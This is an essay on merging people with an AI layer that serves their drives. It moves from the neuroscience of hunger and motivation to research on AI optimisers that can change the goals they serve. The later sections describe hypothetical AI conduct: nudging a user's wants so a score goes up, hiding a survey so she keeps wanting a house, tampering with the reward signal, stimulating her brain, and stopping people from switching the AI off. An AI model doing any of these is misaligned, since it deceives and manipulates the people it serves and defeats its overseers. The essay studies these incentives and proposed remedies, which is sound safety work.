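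Someone built Janet's AI, and someone presumably updates it. Some updates are acceptable even if the maker doesn't ask the user first. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that supplies its user with facts about women's basketball. If the maker fixes a bug that produces wrong answers, the fix technically changes what the user believes, but the user wanted true answers all along and would be annoyed if the bug were left in place. An update that changed which dinners seemed appealing couldn't be justified this way.

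Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo conclude from the extended mind thesis that manufacturers should not update a device that extends someone's mind without informed consent, since modifying it would be comparable to modifying the brain. This is a good rule, but it is hard to follow. If the AI half helps a person think, it will also help them decide whether to accept the update, so the company that trained it would have influenced their decision. A company that sells one model to a hundred million people is also unlikely to keep a separate version running for each customer who refuses an update.

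So whichever position the advocate takes, the reply does not give the woman the protection it seemed to offer. If the AI is not part of her, it is another party and can manipulate her in the ordinary way. If it is part of her, a company that retrains it without her agreement is altering her mind.

She would be better placed if she controlled the updates and could keep an old version for as long as she liked, though the AI would still have arrived with tendencies that its developers chose. Mele has a case like this too, in which a goddess called Diana creates an embryo knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Many people think that Ernie isn't responsible for doing it. But he is much harder to distinguish from ordinary people than Sally is, because nobody interferes with him once he exists, and no one picks the character they are born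 with. A woman who began with a ready-made AI half and could revise it afterwards, as people revise their habits, might reasonably come to call it hers. If the company can revise it overnight, she is in Sally's position and may wake up with a new want that fits everything she now cares about.

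## Which parts of the brain set human goals, and how far thought rewrites them

People get their starting character from their genes and upbringing, not from a company's training run. Musk traces their wants to simple drives low in the brain, a claim biologists can check. A division of labour something like the one he describes seems to exist, but much of the history behind his claim is wrong, and "limbic system" is a poor name for the source of human drives.

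### From a border to a lizard

The word "limbic" originally described a location. It comes from *limbus*, Latin for "border", and the French anatomist Paul Broca used it in 1878 for the curved rim of the cortex (Rajmohan and Mohandas, *The limbic system*, 2007). The link with emotion came largely from the American James Papez, who proposed in 1937 that emotions depend on a loop of connections. According to *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion*, this loop ran from the hippocampus through the hypothalamus, thalamus and cingulate cortex, then back to the hippocampus.

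Paul MacLean became fascinated by epileptic patients who felt strange mixtures of emotion and bodily sensation. He extended Papez's idea to more of the brain and coined the term "limbic system" in 1952. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of electrical brain stimulation, he thought the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, was important for expressing emotion, but that only the cortex could experience it with full consciousness.

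Paul MacLean later made the limbic system the middle part of what he called the triune brain. The oldest part, which he traced to reptiles, handled movement and breathing. The limbic system came from early mammals and handled emotion, and the newest part of the cortex handled language and reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his description of them as "three interconnected biological computers". Carl Sagan's bestseller *The Dragons of Eden* popularized the idea, and people still blame their "lizard brain" when they lose their temper. Musk's version leaves out the reptilian part and adds a computer as the top layer.

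The idea that the brain is built in stacked layers is older than MacLean. *Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) traces it to the nineteenth century, when the neurologist Hughlings Jackson taught that higher brain centres restrain lower ones. In 1896 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger asked readers to imagine fitting a reptile's brain inside a marsupial's. He thought the part of the marsupial's brain left over was the new brain, which was a reasonable guess from the rough anatomy he had.

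Specialists in brain evolution gave up this picture long ago, but Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen found that psychologists were still teaching it. Of the 20 introductory textbooks they checked, 14 discussed how brains evolved, and only two of those got it right. Their 2020 article, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, explains that living species do not form a ladder with humans at the top, and that complex brains have evolved separately many times, in octopuses for example. Evolution usually modifies existing parts, as it did when the forelimbs of bats' ancestors became wings, rather than adding new parts on top of finished old ones. All vertebrates have structures related to the human cortex, and every mammal has a prefrontal cortex, the region people associate with planning.

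Musk's analogy needs only a source of wants and something clever that serves it, whichever came first. But the layered story makes merging with AI look like the next step in a series. If evolution had attached a clever cortex to a complete, much simpler brain, and the two had worked well together, that would be an encouraging precedent for attaching an AI to a complete human. Evolution never did this, because the ancestors of the cortex and the hypothalamus were already working together in the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, and have been adapting to each other ever since.

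### Which parts belong together

Pessoa and colleagues object to the concept of a limbic system as well as to the story about its age. They write that the idea of a limbic brain "has no stable meaning" and mostly serves as another name for a supposed emotional brain. Researchers often reason in a circle, calling a structure emotional because it belongs to the limbic system and including it in the limbic system because it seems emotional.

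Much of the amygdala grows from the same part of the embryo as the cortex, and it connects with every major division of the cortex. Pessoa and colleagues argue that it takes part in thinking and acting as well as feeling. Popular accounts instead treat it as an alarm bell beneath the thinking brain.

Some evidence suggests that the traditional limbic structures do form a group. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, compared brain measurements from 182 mammal species. They calculated how large each structure should be for the size of the brain's core, then compared that with its actual size. Species with a larger hippocampus than expected also tended to have a larger amygdala and larger smell-processing areas, but a smaller neocortex, the newer type of cortex. The nine-banded armadillo, for example, has a hippocampus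 twice the expected size and a neocortex a little over a third of the expected size.

But Imam and colleagues explain the pattern by wiring. They reject the lizard-brain story and do not conclude that these structures produce drives. Vision and touch have a spatial layout, so the neocortex can keep neighbouring points together in orderly maps. Smells and memories have no such layout, and the limbic areas connect in a more scattered way. For this analysis, they counted the region that contains the hypothalamus as part of the core, not as a limbic structure.

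Byrnes admits that his division between a steering and a learning subsystem resembles the old story, but he argues that it escapes the objections because it sorts parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, not by how old they are. Even fruit flies have both kinds of circuit. He counts the amygdala and hippocampus as learners, so most of what people picture when they hear "limbic system" belongs with the cortex in the learning subsystem. "Hypothalamus and brainstem" would be a more accurate name for what Musk has in mind.

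The best recent evidence for Byrnes's division comes from counting cell types. Researchers have now mapped the cell types of the whole mouse brain, and Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex. As the learning regions get bigger, they mostly add more copies of the same few cell types, while the steering regions add new types.

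Chen and Macosko explain the difference by what each subsystem has to do. A general learning method can run on the same hardware whether it is learning faces or music, but innate behaviour needs more specialised circuits. To swallow, an animal has to work dozens of muscles in the right order without breathing in its food, and it cannot safely learn this by trial and error. Its genes have to build the circuit in advance, along with hundreds of others for different jobs.

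This supports the idea that deep regions contain a lot of innate machinery, but it doesn't show that the machinery sets the cortex's goals. An animal would need a complicated swallowing circuit even if that circuit never sent the cortex a reward. The proposal also isn't independent of Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem idea and helping with the writing. To find out whether drives come from these deep regions, researchers have to switch one on there, or remove the cortex, and see what the animal wants.

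### Switching on hunger

AgRP hunger neurons stop firing within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before its first bite. This makes it hard to see how they could cause the animal to eat.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, solved this by stimulating the neurons when there was nothing to eat. They used mice whose AgRP neurons respond to light. The mice had plenty of food at home and were tested at a time of day when mice eat little. The researchers shone light on the neurons for an hour in an empty chamber, then turned the light off and brought in food.

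The mice ate almost as much as they would after a night without food. Every mouse did this on its first trial, before it could have learned to connect the light with food. Even one minute of stimulation more than doubled what they ate, from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect was still strong when the researchers made them wait half an hour for the food. The signal seems to build up downstream of the hunger neurons and persist after their activity falls. By contrast, mice drank a great deal while the researchers stimulated their thirst neurons, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on how much they drank.

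The stimulated mice also worked for food. When each pellet took more lever presses than the last, they pressed the lever 223 times on average, and pressed a second lever that did nothing only 28 times. An hour of activity in a small group of cells gave well-fed mice a goal, and they pursued it using what the researchers had taught them earlier about the working lever.

### The salt lever

A hungry mouse wants food, which it has always liked. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a bodily need could also make an animal want something it had only ever hated. They taught rats that sugar water would flow into their mouths when one lever appeared, and water about as salty as the Dead Sea when another did. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves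 against the far wall.

Then the researchers gave the rats drugs that left their bodies badly short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared again, this time without salt water. The rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever, even though they had not yet learned that salt would now taste good.

In the textbook learning formula, the estimated value of something changes only when a new reward arrives. If the salt lever's value was minus 3, it should have stayed there until the rats tasted salt again. The rats' past experience of the lever was entirely bad, so Robinson and Berridge present the experiment as evidence against the dominant view that desires are simply the product of past rewards.

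In Byrnes's explanation, which fits his theory, the rats' learning subsystem had learned that the lever predicted salt, and that remained true. The steering subsystem determines how good or bad salt is, and its valuation had changed overnight. If so, drives can immediately change the value of what the cortex already knows, as well as train it slowly over a lifetime. This is closer to Musk's idea of an impulse passed upwards. But it makes a human-AI version harder to build, because an AI that had learned a person's tastes perfectly would still misjudge the salt lever unless it could also detect the state of that person's body.

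### Wanting without a cortex

Rats still feed, groom, fight and mate after researchers remove their cortex, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* reports that these rats also still find electrical stimulation of certain deep brain regions rewarding.

*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes a class exercise in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had sixteen graduate students each watch two rats for half an hour. One rat had had its cortex removed at three days old, and the other had had a sham operation. When Panksepp asked which was which, twelve students chose wrongly, because the rat without a cortex seemed livelier and more curious. Had all the students been guessing, twelve or more would have been wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. The exercise shows that students expect a damaged animal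 to be dull, and that liveliness does not need a cortex. It did not test whether the rat without a cortex could pursue anything that took longer than half an hour.

Nobody could do this experiment on people, but a rare condition called hydranencephaly comes close. A stroke or other problem around the time of birth destroys nearly all of the cortex, and fluid fills the space. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who wrote *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), spent a week with five families whose children had the condition. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that the children were missing roughly 80 per cent of their brains.

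In a passage quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Merker says he took four hours of video and read more than 26,000 messages between parents and carers. The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they were not, seemingly at the right moments. Families who love a child may see more in a smile than a stranger would, and some of the children may have had a little working cortex left. Still, after reading Merker, it would be hard to maintain that they had no likes or dislikes.

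White goes further and argues that feelings arise below the cortex and that the cortex only restrains them. He points out that stimulating the cortex of awake patients usually produces sensations, movements or scraps of memory, while stimulating deeper regions produces emotions more reliably. Some patients whose seizures begin in the hypothalamus burst out laughing and occasionally report feeling amused. This is decent evidence that deep regions can produce feelings, but weaker evidence that the cortex can't, because an electrical pulse is crude and might fail to reproduce an emotion that depends on many scattered cells.

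A goal also involves much more than a feeling. The rats without a cortex had drives but were bad at fitting them to circumstances, and often fed or mated at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

### What the cortex adds

Even human hunger depends partly on memory. In 1998 the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues served lunch to two men with such severe amnesia that they could not remember eating it. Ten to thirty minutes later the researchers offered them another lunch, and they ate it and usually started on a third. Their stomachs must have been sending some signals of fullness, but these did not stop them. Most people turn down a second lunch partly because they know they have just had one.

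Damasio's patients had trouble making decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low behind the forehead, near the midline. One of them, whom he called Elliot, still did well on intelligence tests after surgery to remove a brain tumour. But at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

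In the 1990s, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game to find out what had gone wrong in such patients. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such heavy penalties that ten cards lose $250 on balance. The other two pay only $50 a card, but ten cards make a profit of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. They also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a $100 deck, some of them before they could explain what was wrong with it.

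Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat before choosing from the risky decks, and they kept choosing them, some even after working out which decks were bad. They did react when they lost money, so they still minded losing. Damasio concluded that the brain normally marks an option as good or bad with a trace of the bodily feeling it is likely to lead to. He called these traces somatic markers.

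Other researchers doubt that the sweating matters so much. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that most knew which decks were better much earlier than Bechara's team had thought. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards so that the risky decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with ventromedial damage then played normally, which suggests that their main difficulty was giving up a first impression.

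The somatic-marker theory may therefore be wrong about the body, but the patients still matter for Musk's analogy. Barak and others cite them as evidence that reasoning needs emotion, and *Doubled-Edged Swords in the Biology of Conflict* credits Damasio with showing that it is false to separate the two. But the damage was in the cortex, and the patients kept their drives and most of their reasoning. They had trouble using what they cared about to choose between possible futures, which is a function of the cortex, the layer that supposedly just serves the limbic system.

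### Where a sense of justice comes from

Hunger is easy to explain if wants come from the lower parts of the brain. It is harder to explain why someone gives up her evenings to campaign for fair treatment of strangers. Musk partly conceded to Fridman on motives of this kind.

Chen and Macosko argue that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are innate drives, as much a part of the steering subsystem as thirst. They point to experiments in which stimulating particular cells made rodents behave as if they had been alone too long. Doctors have reported that stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus of human patients produced despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity. Asterisk reports that Harvard researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards.

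None of these circuits could contain the idea of justice. Byrnes would explain caring about justice much as he explains laughing at jokes, as an innate reaction that learning gradually attaches to more abstract ideas. A child who feels bad when her brother cries may grow up to feel bad about an unjust law. Byrnes also notes that some very capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. They can understand fairness without caring about it, as we would expect if caring didn't come from intelligence.

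This theory is plausible but very hard to test. It rules out very little, because almost any aim could begin in some innate reaction if learning can carry the reaction far enough. It also leaves most of the content of people's aims to the cortex. Two sisters with much the same instincts can disagree about taxes while both sincerely want justice, and nothing in the hypothalamus could settle which of them is right. Opponents can add that people sometimes change their moral views because of an argument, even when the conclusion is inconvenient and makes them feel worse. Hume would say that the argument showed them how to satisfy a passion they already had. Philosophers have disagreed about this for nearly three centuries, and brain stimulation is unlikely to settle it.

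In 1999, Steven Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two patients whose cases suggest that both sides are partly right. Each patient had damage to the prefrontal cortex before the age of 16 months. As adults they stole, lied and showed little remorse, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what would be right. Two cases can't prove much, but it looks as though a child needs a working prefrontal cortex to develop moral aims at all, whatever the drives contribute.

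Musk is roughly right that motivation comes from below the cortex, if he means that it comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem and includes affection and curiosity as well as appetite. But the cortex also helps shape goals, so he is wrong if he means that it only carries them out.

### What people have done to their drives

The cortex serves the drives, which Musk finds reassuring, but the history of food, sex and drugs is less reassuring because people also evade, exploit and edit drives. People serve a drive when they get what it evolved to secure, for example by cooking dinner or booking a table. They evade it when they trigger the satisfaction without getting that thing. They exploit a drive when they use someone else's to get something for themselves. They edit a drive when they change how strong it is or what it is for.

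Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex while avoiding reproduction, which is the reason evolution produced that desire. Hundreds of millions of people use it, and most do not feel that they are cheating anyone.

Artificial sweeteners are closer to cheating, because their taste signals energy that they don't supply. A 2017 University of Pennsylvania study found that the hunger neurons of mice quieten at the sight or taste of food, but soon become active again if no calories follow. Keeping hunger down therefore also depends on calories, which a diet drink doesn't provide. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against relying on sweeteners to control weight because it had found no lasting benefit.

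Exploiting a drive usually takes two people, one with a craving and one with something to sell. Chen and Macosko list sugar, addictive drugs and social media among the things people have designed to trigger drives that evolved in a very different world. The journalist Michael Moss described in 2013 how a consultant developed a new flavour of Dr Pepper by preparing 61 slight variations and running nearly 4,000 tastings. The company only had to keep changing the recipe and watching how people reacted, and did not need to understand the hypothalamus. The consultant was using cortical reasoning to serve the company's goal of earning revenue, by exploiting other people's liking for sugar.

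Until recently, people had few good ways to change a drive. People on hunger strike override their hunger without getting rid of it. So do most dieters, and most of them eventually give in. Drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, now let people reduce the hunger itself. In a November 2025 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 12 per cent of American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug, some of them for diabetes, and 18 per cent said they had ever taken one.

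These drugs act partly on the same neurons that made the well-fed mice eat. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that one such drug quietened these hunger neurons in mice, and that stimulating the neurons with light restored some of the appetite of mice on the drug. Because it restored only some, the drug probably acts elsewhere too. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, as do regions involved in craving.

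People who take the drugs often say they have stopped thinking about food all the time, and trials support this. In a 2017 trial, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On semaglutide, they ate about a quarter less when they could eat as much as they liked, and they had fewer cravings and less interest in fatty food. A nine-week trial published in 2025 tested low doses in only 48 people with alcohol use disorder. Those on the drug craved alcohol less and drank less on the days when they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

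The change in hunger lasts only as long as the treatment. When people in one large trial stopped taking semaglutide, they regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year, presumably because their hunger had come back much as it was before.

Brain stimulation has unintentionally changed more specific tastes. In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described Mr B, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been very interested in music, though he mildly preferred the Rolling Stones and songs in Dutch. About six months after the stimulation began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened to almost nothing else. He returned to his old favourites when the batteries ran down, and to Cash when his doctors restored the stimulation.

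He is only one patient, and he might have come to love Johnny Cash without the stimulation. But his liking for the music came and went with the charge in the device's battery, which is hard to explain as an ordinary change of taste. He felt that he had simply come to love the music, not that something was interfering with him, and someone else noticed the connection.

### Why people edit a drive

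The woman who cannot stop eating at nine at night might take semaglutide because she fears a heart attack, because she wants to look different at a wedding, or because her doctor has frightened her. In each case she is using her intelligence to weaken one drive for the sake of others, such as the desire to live or to be attractive, so her cortex is not acting independently of her drives. Similarly, someone who takes a drug to stop craving alcohol may be doing it to keep a family. If compassion is also a drive, then even a person who tries to lose the taste for meat out of pity for animals is using one drive to weaken another.

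This explanation does not clearly cover people who want to change an appetite because they have decided it is wrong. Whether that decision itself comes from a drive depends on the argument about justice. But fear, vanity and affection explain enough of people's efforts to change their appetites to support a modest defence of Musk, because in those cases people are using thought to satisfy some drives by changing others.

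For most of history, the cortex had no way to change hunger, so the fact that it didn't is poor evidence of restraint. Once an effective drug for reducing hunger became available, about one American adult in eight was taking it within a few years. The cortex's earlier deference to limbic goals was partly due to a lack of tools, and an AI that knew a person well and could influence her, with or without an implant, might have those tools.

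When people want to weaken one drive, their other drives hold them back. Someone who took a drug that removed all interest in food would soon miss having dinner with friends, and would probably worry about getting weak. Chen and Macosko describe evolution's solution as a system of checks and balances among many opposing drives. A chess program, by contrast, is judged only on whether it wins or loses.

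An AI layer would not necessarily work this way. If developers had trained it to respond to everything the woman cares about, it might suggest semaglutide for the same reasons she would give, and leave the decision to her. If they had trained it on a single measure, such as how satisfied she says she is, its reason for changing her hunger would come from outside all her drives, as the soft-drink company's did. Her fear of illness or fondness for long dinners might still make her object, but the AI could have just as much reason to change those drives too.

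## What an optimiser does when it can change the goals it serves

An optimiser is a system that looks for the action that earns it the highest score. If the score depends on whether a person gets what she wants, the optimiser can raise it by getting her the thing or by changing what she wants. Her want is then an influenceable goal, one that the optimiser serves and can also change. Whether the optimiser has any reason to change it depends on how its developers calculate the score.

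### The house by the sea

Suppose the woman wants a house by the sea, and her AI has a 0.4 chance of finding one she can afford. It could first try to interest her in a flat with a balcony in town, which it has a 0.95 chance of finding. This nudge has a 0.8 chance of working. If it fails, she still wants the house, and the AI looks for one.

Developers might score the AI by whether she ends up satisfied:

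with the nudge: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84

without the nudge: 0.40

Or they might score it by whether she gets what she originally asked for, so that a flat counts for nothing:

with the nudge: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

without the nudge: 0.40

An AI will nudge her if it maximises her later satisfaction, but leave her alone if it maximises her original goal. This difference doesn't require different abilities or any wish to deceive her.

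When the AI is scored on satisfaction, its gain from nudging is the chance that the nudge works multiplied by the difference between its chances of finding the flat and the house. In this example, the gain is 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. Even a nudge that worked one time in a hundred would add something if trying it had no downside. The AI has most reason to change the wants it is worst at satisfying. If it had a 0.9 chance of finding the house, nudging would add only 0.04.

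Nudging her towards the flat may still score higher even if she would like it less than the house. If she were only half as pleased with the flat as with the house, nudging would score 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is more than 0.40.

### Which version of the person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of this problem. The world is in some state s, and the person is in some cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects their judgement, including wants, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, a rule that gives every step a number according to how much the person in that state likes it. When the AI takes an action a, the chance of what happens next is:

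T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person moves to θ′, given their previous states and the AI's action. In the house example, s is the home she has, θ is the home she wants, and the nudge is an action that changes θ with probability 0.8. The usual model of reinforcement learning has a single, fixed reward function.

Carroll and colleagues keep her wants, θ, separate from the other facts about the world because people have views now about what should happen to them later, when they may want something else. A single reward function that treated her wants as one more fact would hide the choice of which view counts.

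Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. An AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them. He currently rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

One obvious way to score the AI is by what Bob wants at each moment. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first and then 100 twice, for a higher total of 100. Recommender systems that learn from people's clicks work roughly this way. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for people who can change once and never change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average, making the change always scores higher over a long enough period.

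Scoring by Bob's final wants, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight, is worse. The conspiracy theorist he has become rates even the first step, so his initial disgust doesn't count. Training a chatbot on people's ratings has some of the same weakness, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

Scoring the AI by Bob's initial wants protects him as long as he isn't a conspiracy theorist to begin with. If he is, the AI keeps him one, and draws him back in if he starts to lose interest. This way of scoring can even lead the AI to change people. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial wants will coax him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

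Carroll and colleagues also consider more cautious approaches. The AI could serve the wants a person would have had without it. It could serve their wants at each moment without ever altering how those wants develop. It could look only one step ahead, so that it never plans to benefit from changing the person's wants. This would not prevent bad influence that works immediately, such as clickbait. Or the AI could act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to its doing nothing.

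They then add Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that now, but once she had some energy she would want the AI to nudge her whenever she was tired. This is what the AI would do in each case:

| Whose wants count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
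| The person's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Nudges her |
| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
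| The person's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Every version of the person's, compared with an inactive AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

In every row, Bob and Diana get the same treatment, because Carroll and colleagues gave their cases the same numbers. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no formula that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently.

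The two cases probably differ in how each person would feel about the change itself. On a calm Sunday, Diana might well agree to let the AI nudge her all week, but Bob would never agree to a course of conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the reward functions in their model cannot rate a change from one set of wants to another. The model therefore leaves out the judgements that Frankfurt thought made someone a person.

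Some influence helps the person being influenced. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes an AI coach that deliberately changes how people make decisions. It might offer them a badge, or ask them to imagine a future event as if it were happening now so that they give the future more weight. The coach earns reward when the person reaches the goal, and loses some when it intervenes or when the person gives up. If the person chose the goal, the coach is changing their patience to help them reach it, which most people would welcome.

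The last rule in the table comes closest to allowing only changes a person would approve of. An AI can follow it and still do some good, but often the rule permits only inaction. It can also permit nudging. Suppose the woman would have only a 0.05 chance of getting her house without the AI. Nudging gives her original self 0.08, and gives the self who wants the flat 0.76 instead of nothing. Both versions of her prefer the nudging AI to an inactive one, so the rule permits the nudge, even though honest help would have given her original self 0.40. The less she can do without the AI, the less the rule protects her, and someone who had merged with an AI might be able to do very little without it.

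### When she has learned something

Scoring the AI by her original goal stops it from talking her out of the house, but can also give it a reason to hide the best argument against buying. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a survey will find the cliff under the house crumbling, in which case she will no longer want the house and will refuse to sign. An AI scored on whether she gets the house has an expected score of 0.40 if it keeps the survey from her, and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if it shows her the survey.

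A defender could say that the developers recorded the wrong goal, because she really wanted a pleasant and safe place to live and the house was only a means to that. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not normally count as a change in someone's reward function. But methods that learn what people want from their choices and ratings tend not to separate those wants from beliefs, moods and mistakes, so the AI may have learned only that she wants a house by the sea.

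People also change in ways that don't correct a mistake. The woman might have a child, or fall in love with the city. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do more. Every dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. The player starts out liking only plates. A robot that serves the player's wants at each moment would block the plates until the player came to like handling onions. A robot that serves the player's initial wants would stop them from picking up an onion, in case they came to like it.

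Developers could regularly ask people what they want and retrain the AI on the answers. That would let the AI learn the woman's new goals after she has a child, but it would not help Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developers he wants to stay one.

### Interfering with the source of the reward

An AI might also leave a person's wants alone and interfere with whatever measures them, which researchers call reward tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced AI that learned from rewards would have an incentive to tamper with them, even if people gave the rewards accurately.

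Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI learns from experience which actions bring more reward, but two explanations fit everything it has seen. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

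The AI could test what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the AI would conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees. Its best plan would then be to control that input. People would presumably try to switch it off, so it would also have to stop them.

Cohen thinks such an optimiser would keep trying to make its reward more secure. Even with a 99.9999 per cent chance of keeping its reward, it could use more energy and materials to raise that chance to 99.99999 per cent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports his conclusion that such an AI would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

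The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. The AI forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the idea that its reward comes from the camera.
4. It can test that idea cheaply.
5. If nobody can show in theory that something is impossible, an AI with enough possible actions can probably do it.
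6. It can defeat people who try to stop it.

Some of these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the hypothesis that winning earns reward is much simpler than the hypothesis that there is a planet with a computer on it that registers wins. Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic AI that would not run the test. An AI that optimised only its next few rewards might not gain enough from the test to run it. Developers could also try telling the AI that rewards from pieces of paper don't count, perhaps by pressing a button whenever one appears. But the evidence would fit equally well with the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button, and the AI could adopt that instead.

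The podcast also discusses a deeper objection, that an AI trained with rewards need not want rewards. Training strengthens whatever the AI was doing and attending to when the reward arrived. If it was picking up rubbish, it may come to care about rubbish. Later it might understand that a button controls its reward and still have no interest in pressing it, much as someone can believe that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it for the sake of their children. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, but many use contraception.

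Cohen answers that an AI able to handle unfamiliar tasks must work out what earns reward as it goes, as people do in a new video game. If it deliberately pursues reward in those tasks, it may do so elsewhere. The objection shows that reward tampering is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that an AI would come to care about the right things instead. The objection is also weaker for language models, because they learn a great deal about rewards, and about people who cheat to get them, from text before anyone trains them with rewards.

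The argument applies most directly to an AI that keeps learning from rewards while people use it. A model frozen after training can no longer learn that the piece of paper worked. But the limbic analogy fits best when the woman's reactions keep training the AI, which also gives the AI the most opportunity to tamper.

In a merged mind, her brain would take the place of the box, and the implant would take the place of the camera. The AI could falsify the implant's readings or stimulate her brain to produce the signals it was looking for. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a real precedent for the stimulation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner increased rats' reward directly by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. An AI that did this to the woman might not need to defeat all of humanity, because the person best placed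 to switch it off would be content.

### What it would cost to remove the incentive

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an AI should judge every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. Such an AI would gain nothing by rewriting its reward function to always give the maximum score, because the current function gives no credit for scores the new one would produce.

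This is a good solution when the reward function is software that should stay as it is. Applied to the woman's wants, it means judging the nudge by her current desire for a house, which gives 0.08 against 0.40. That protects her from the nudge, but it also gives the AI a reason to hide the survey.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove only an AI's incentive to get results by changing a person's wants. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests roughly this test for such an incentive: if the AI could choose its effect on the person's wants separately from its other effects, would the choice matter to its score?

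Developers first draw a diagram of causes, in which the AI's actions affect her satisfaction in two ways, by changing which homes she can get and by changing which home she wants. They score the AI only for effects that travel through the homes, and they calculate those effects as if her wants were what they would have been had the AI taken some default action. Under that default she would have gone on wanting the house, so the AI can expect 0.40 whether it nudges her or not, and it has no incentive to nudge her.

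It also has no reason to avoid changing her wants by accident, because its score would stay the same if it did. Its score wouldn't rise if it helped her change in ways she would welcome, as a good teacher does. And because it serves the wants she would have had anyway, it would still push Derek into poetry.

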